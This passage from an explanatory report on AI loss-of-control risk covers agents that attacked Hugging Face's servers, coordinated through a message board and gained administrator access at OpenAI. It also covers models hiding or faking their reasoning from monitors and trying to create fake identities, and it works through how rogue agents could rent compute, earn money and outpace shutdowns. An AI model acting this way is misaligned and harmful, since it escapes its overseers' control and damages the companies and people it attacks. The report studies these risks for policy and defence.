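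OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This training addresses the causes more directly than monitoring does, but the company has not yet shown how well it works under the kind of pressure seen on the message board.

After the September incident, OpenAI moved its most advanced training into an offline environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, which OpenAI could close before a model found them during ordinary training.

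In November the company added a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, as a Japanese news site reports in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The work also stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In September the whole sequence took:

15 minutes + 3 minutes + 150 minutes = 168 minutes

If the monitors were as fast as they were then and the automatic stop worked, the new sequence would take:

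15 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 16 minutes

Detection takes up nearly all of the remaining time. In the Hugging Face attack, about 11 hours passed between the agents' first successful trick against the company's servers and the first commands they ran there, so 16 minutes would have been quick enough. A faster halt doesn't help if the monitors miss the behaviour altogether, as OpenAI's staff did for weeks in the early summer.

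### What a model would need to run without its developer

A halt order works only on computers the company controls. To keep running without its developer, a model would need a copy of its weights, computers to run them on, money to pay for the computers, and a way to avoid shutdown.

The Hugging Face agents were far from this. They had broken into other companies' servers, but their models still ran on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI's summary mentions no attempt to copy the weights. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and the next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One treated the lockout as a temporary fault and decided to wait for the service to recover.

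The messages outlasted the agents that wrote them. A later group found the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages to prove who had sent them. Discoveries can therefore reach later agents even after every agent in the first group has stopped, as long as the place that stores them survives.

Before these events, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered whether agents that had escaped human control could earn money, buy computing power and multiply. METR found no decisive barrier to their reaching a very large scale. It suggested that they might earn money through email scams and spread themselves across hidden groups of computers. This was an argument about what might be possible, as no model could then do most of the steps.

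*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the steps with 20 groups of tasks, which cover getting resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance in nine groups. Models could rent servers and copy weights from poorly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

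Ten attempts make this a generous standard. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, a better than even chance overall requires only:

1 − (1 − p)^10 > 0.5, or p > 6.7%

A model that failed 14 times out of 15 could almost reach it. That success rate may be good enough for renting a server, where a failed attempt does little harm, but it is much less adequate for stealing weights, because the first failure might alert the company.

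Scores rose quickly afterwards. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that two leading models scored above 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% for the best models of 2023. The Institute still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try to replicate without instructions to do so. Those models are now well behind the leading ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by newer models during hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities, which an agent would need to pass the checks that stopped earlier models.

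### Paying the rent

For an open-weight model, the first requirement is no obstacle, because anyone can download the weights. The cost of running them is easy to estimate. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, compressed so that each takes up half a byte:

1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

That fits on one server with eight specialised chips that have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, which is an assumed price, and a month has 730 hours, the rent is:

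8 × $2.50 × 730 = $14,600 a month

A single agent would have to earn $20 an hour, day and night, to keep running. If it found paid work only a tenth of the time, it would need to earn $200 for each hour it worked.

But one server can run many agents at once, because they all use the same copy of the weights. With 50 agents, the cost for each falls to:

$14,600 ÷ 50 = $292 a month, or 40 cents an hour

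Earning that much may be harder than it sounds, because the agents would have competitors. Anyone can download the same model, rent the same chips and sell its work openly. Competition should push the price of such work down towards the cost of producing it, and a rogue group would also have to pay to stay hidden, so honest work might leave it little or no profit. Fraud could pay far better, which is presumably why METR thought of scams, but victims would complain and banks would investigate.

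Suppose the 50 agents nevertheless earned an average of $1 an hour each. They would take in $36,500 a month and have $21,900 left after the rent, enough for one and a half more servers. One server would become 2.5 in a month if nobody interfered. If defenders shut down a share s of the servers each month, the group grows only when:

2.5 × (1 − s) > 1, or s < 60%

At these earnings, defenders would have to find and close more than 60% of the servers every month to make the group shrink. If the agents earned only enough to cover their rent, closing any servers would shrink it.

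Defenders have some advantages that this sum leaves out. Large servers are expensive and draw a lot of power, and relatively few companies rent them out. Those companies can ask for identification and cut off a customer within minutes. Hugging Face contacted the company that ran an outside service the July agents had been using, and the company locked the agents out. An agent could avoid some of these checks by paying a person to open an account, or by using stolen computers. It would be harder to stop if a government or a criminal gang sheltered it.

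The weights of the most capable models are on their developers' servers, so a model would have to get them out before it could run a copy of itself elsewhere. In July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the company until July 19. OpenAI has not said that the weights could be reached from there. It has since tightened access to them.

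RAND's team thought an AI would need independence from human maintainers to cause extinction, and even a group of agents that met all four requirements would fall far short of that. The group could still commit fraud or break into networks for months, and anyone trying to stop it would have no single company to contact.

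## How likely experts think it is, and what official reviews conclude

A group of agents that nobody could shut down might remain an expensive nuisance, or it might be the start of a takeover. We cannot determine by experiment which is more likely, but governments and companies still have to decide how much to spend on preventing the worst outcomes, so researchers have asked experts for probabilities. Their answers range from 0% to 100%, partly because the experts disagree about AI and partly because they interpret the questions differently.

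### Forecasters and AI researchers

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events). Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the specialists' estimates of the risk were roughly ten times the superforecasters'. One reader calculated that, excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

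It isn't clear whether superforecasters or specialists are the better guide. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. Specialists know more about the subject, but few people who think a danger is negligible make a career of studying it.

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much broader population, researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 list of counterarguments to the case for catastrophe, led the work. Kauk reports that 1,321 researchers estimated the probability, with no deadline, that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

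The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. A headline could use either figure, but neither shows that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

These researchers know how to train neural networks, which helps them judge whether one might go wrong but is little help in judging how many people would escape a pandemic or whether soldiers would obey a machine. They also answered before AI agents could work on their own for days.

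### People who work on the problem

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

The summit was for leaders in the field, so nearly everyone there already thought these dangers were serious enough to build a career on. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the event was selective.

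An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 30%. The average is 3.9%. Now suppose that 2% of the first group and half of the second go to work on AI safety. That makes 18 people who say 1% and 50 who say 30%:

(18 × 1% + 50 × 30%) ÷ 68 ≈ 22%

A survey of only the safety researchers would find an average more than five times as high as a survey of everyone, even if each person gave the same answer in both. The safety researchers may still be right, since some may have joined the field after studying the arguments more carefully than their colleagues. But their agreement with each other is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't already share their view.

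The summit's question also didn't mention AI. A respondent who feared nuclear war or an engineered plague would have included those risks. One wrote that most of their probability of extinction came from sources such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the risk from AI, although AI was clearly the main concern at the event.

### How the wording changes the number

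Extinction is easier to define than disempowerment. One person at the summit put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humanity deliberately handed power to successors who kept many of its values. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives even today. Because they could mean different things by disempowerment, these people could give different probabilities for it even if they agreed about everything that will happen.

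One AI safety researcher who discussed the survey put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these give:

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

A journalist could report the same person's view as a 35% chance of losing the world to machines or a 9% chance of extinction.

The deadline matters about as much. Suppose someone's 25% for the 74 years before 2100 comes from a constant risk each year. The yearly risk is then:

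1 − 0.75^(1/74) ≈ 0.39%

At that rate, the risk is about 4% over ten years and 54% over 200 years. Few people who study AI expect the risk to be constant, since many think the most dangerous period will come when machines first overtake people at most work. Someone who expects most of the danger in the 2030s would give much the same estimate for 2100 as for 2200. AI Impacts' question had no date, so the answers could refer to any of these periods.

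### The opinion of 241 language models

In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much.

The models' agreement is probably weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who answered separately. The models learned from much the same text, which probably included the published survey results, and developers train them in similar ways. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may reflect an average of what people have written.

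A standard formula shows how much information shared errors can remove. If every pair of n answers has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent answers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5:

241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2

The models would then be worth about two independent opinions. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth fewer than ten. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because nobody knows the right answer.

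The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, but their training material may also have been different. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher, which is what we would expect if developers increasingly use the same data and methods.

Kauk also asked for the most likely cause. Models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers and almost never chose malicious use. They may have been repeating written arguments about existential risk, which mostly concern machines with goals of their own. Weighing the published experiments would probably have led them to choose malicious use more often, since the biological trials and most of the real cyberattacks concern misuse.

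### What the official reviews conclude

The broadest official review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report gives no probability for loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It says some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

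The review lists three conditions for loss of control: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. That opportunity depends on the system's access, its permissions and what it is connected to. For example, an agent that can change settings on a power grid has more opportunity to do damage than one that answers customers' questions.

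Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track during longer ones. Models that deceived people or evaded oversight in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Loss of control would require a system to combine several such abilities over a long period while people tried to stop it.

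Part of that verdict is now out of date. Since February, agents have completed tasks that take people a week, broken into a hardened test network and organised a days-long attack on a real company without permission. The finding about persistence has held up better, because the agents in that attack depended on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. The review also found too little evidence to say whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into loss of control, and a few months of faster progress doesn't provide that evidence.

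A newer official assessment covers the attack. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

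The two bodies define loss of control differently. The UN panel uses the term whenever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI arguably lost control for several days in July by that definition, but not by the February one, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, calls the year's incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control. That fairly describes how safeguards can fail, but temporary failures do not establish the probability of a permanent one.

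Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a company's poor oversight as a technical mystery about a model and neglected ordinary corporate liability. They have a point, since OpenAI reduced the safeguards and missed early warnings. But the panel said in its announcement that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and poor management wouldn't explain why so many agents joined the attack. If the critics are right that liability would make companies more careful, the risk depends partly on lawmakers, and a forecast for 2100 has to include a guess about what they will do.

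The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out in July, after a May meeting of more than 100 participants. It describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can measure separate abilities, such as copying a model to a new server, but success at one of these is not evidence that a system could escape human control permanently. Tests also tend to understate the worst case, because a system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find.

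Casper and Mindermann express more concern about small autonomous agents than the February review does. They point to existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and report credible fears that some AI systems could soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Like an invasive species, such systems could do lasting damage without taking over the world, so the warning is more about agents that persist than about human extinction.

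These reviews aren't independent of one another. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the February review, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Casper helped write the February review, and Mindermann advised its chair. The Singapore document cites that review for its claim that current abilities are insufficient for loss of control. The three reviews therefore shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations, though the overlap doesn't make their conclusion wrong, and many people with different views commented on the documents.

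### What staff at the laboratories fear

People inside AI companies have seen models that outside reviewers haven't. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Her report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

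The sources say that the strongest models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, outsiders who study only public models may be underestimating the danger. The sources' access is the best reason to take the report seriously, but it also makes their claims hard to check.

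Interviews with two dozen people can't show how common their fear is among staff, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and the article gives no figure for how many staff disagree. Their fear also can't be read as an estimate of existential risk, because a model that would help criminals break into hospitals could be too dangerous to release even if it had no chance of ending humanity.

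In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. The summer's incidents support Anthropic's first point, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

### Estimating something that has never happened

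Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year. Nobody has a comparable record for AI takeovers, and an extinction would leave no one to record it. The years since ChatGPT's release tell us very little. Suppose the chance of a takeover were the same every year, p. The chance of four years without one would be:

(1 − p)^4

If the yearly risk is p, the chance of four quiet years is (1 − p)^4, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 53%. Four quiet years are therefore compatible with almost any yearly risk from zero to one half. They also aren't four trials of the same thing, because the models of 2026 are so different from those of 2023. Stix and colleagues chose not to estimate how likely any of their loss-of-control scenarios was.

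Other industries also have to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. Engineers can work out the risk of a nuclear meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. Casper and Mindermann recommend borrowing such methods, and they note that similar structured analysis was crucial in debates about smoking and the ozone layer before the full harm was visible.

For AI, the method has a serious weakness. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

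0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

Unlike a faulty valve or pump, an agent that is trying to get past the safeguards may find one trick that works on all of them, and then the chance that they all fail could be as high as one in 100.

A rough estimate can still help with a decision. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its current value, and two people put that risk at 5% and 0.1%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

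8.2 billion × 5% × 1% = 4.1 million

8.2 billion × 0.1% × 1% = 82,000

These two people's estimates differ by a factor of 50, yet both should support the measure if it is cheap. They would probably disagree about halting AI development for a decade, which would cost far more. Arguing over the exact probability is therefore worthwhile mainly for expensive decisions.

Asking forecasters about nearer events also makes their estimates more useful, because other people can check the answers. Experts overestimated how many beginners would finish Active Site's laboratory tasks, and Cotra underestimated how quickly models would learn to do long tasks. We can't infer the chance of extinction from these errors, but a forecaster who records them gives others some basis for deciding how much to trust the next estimate.
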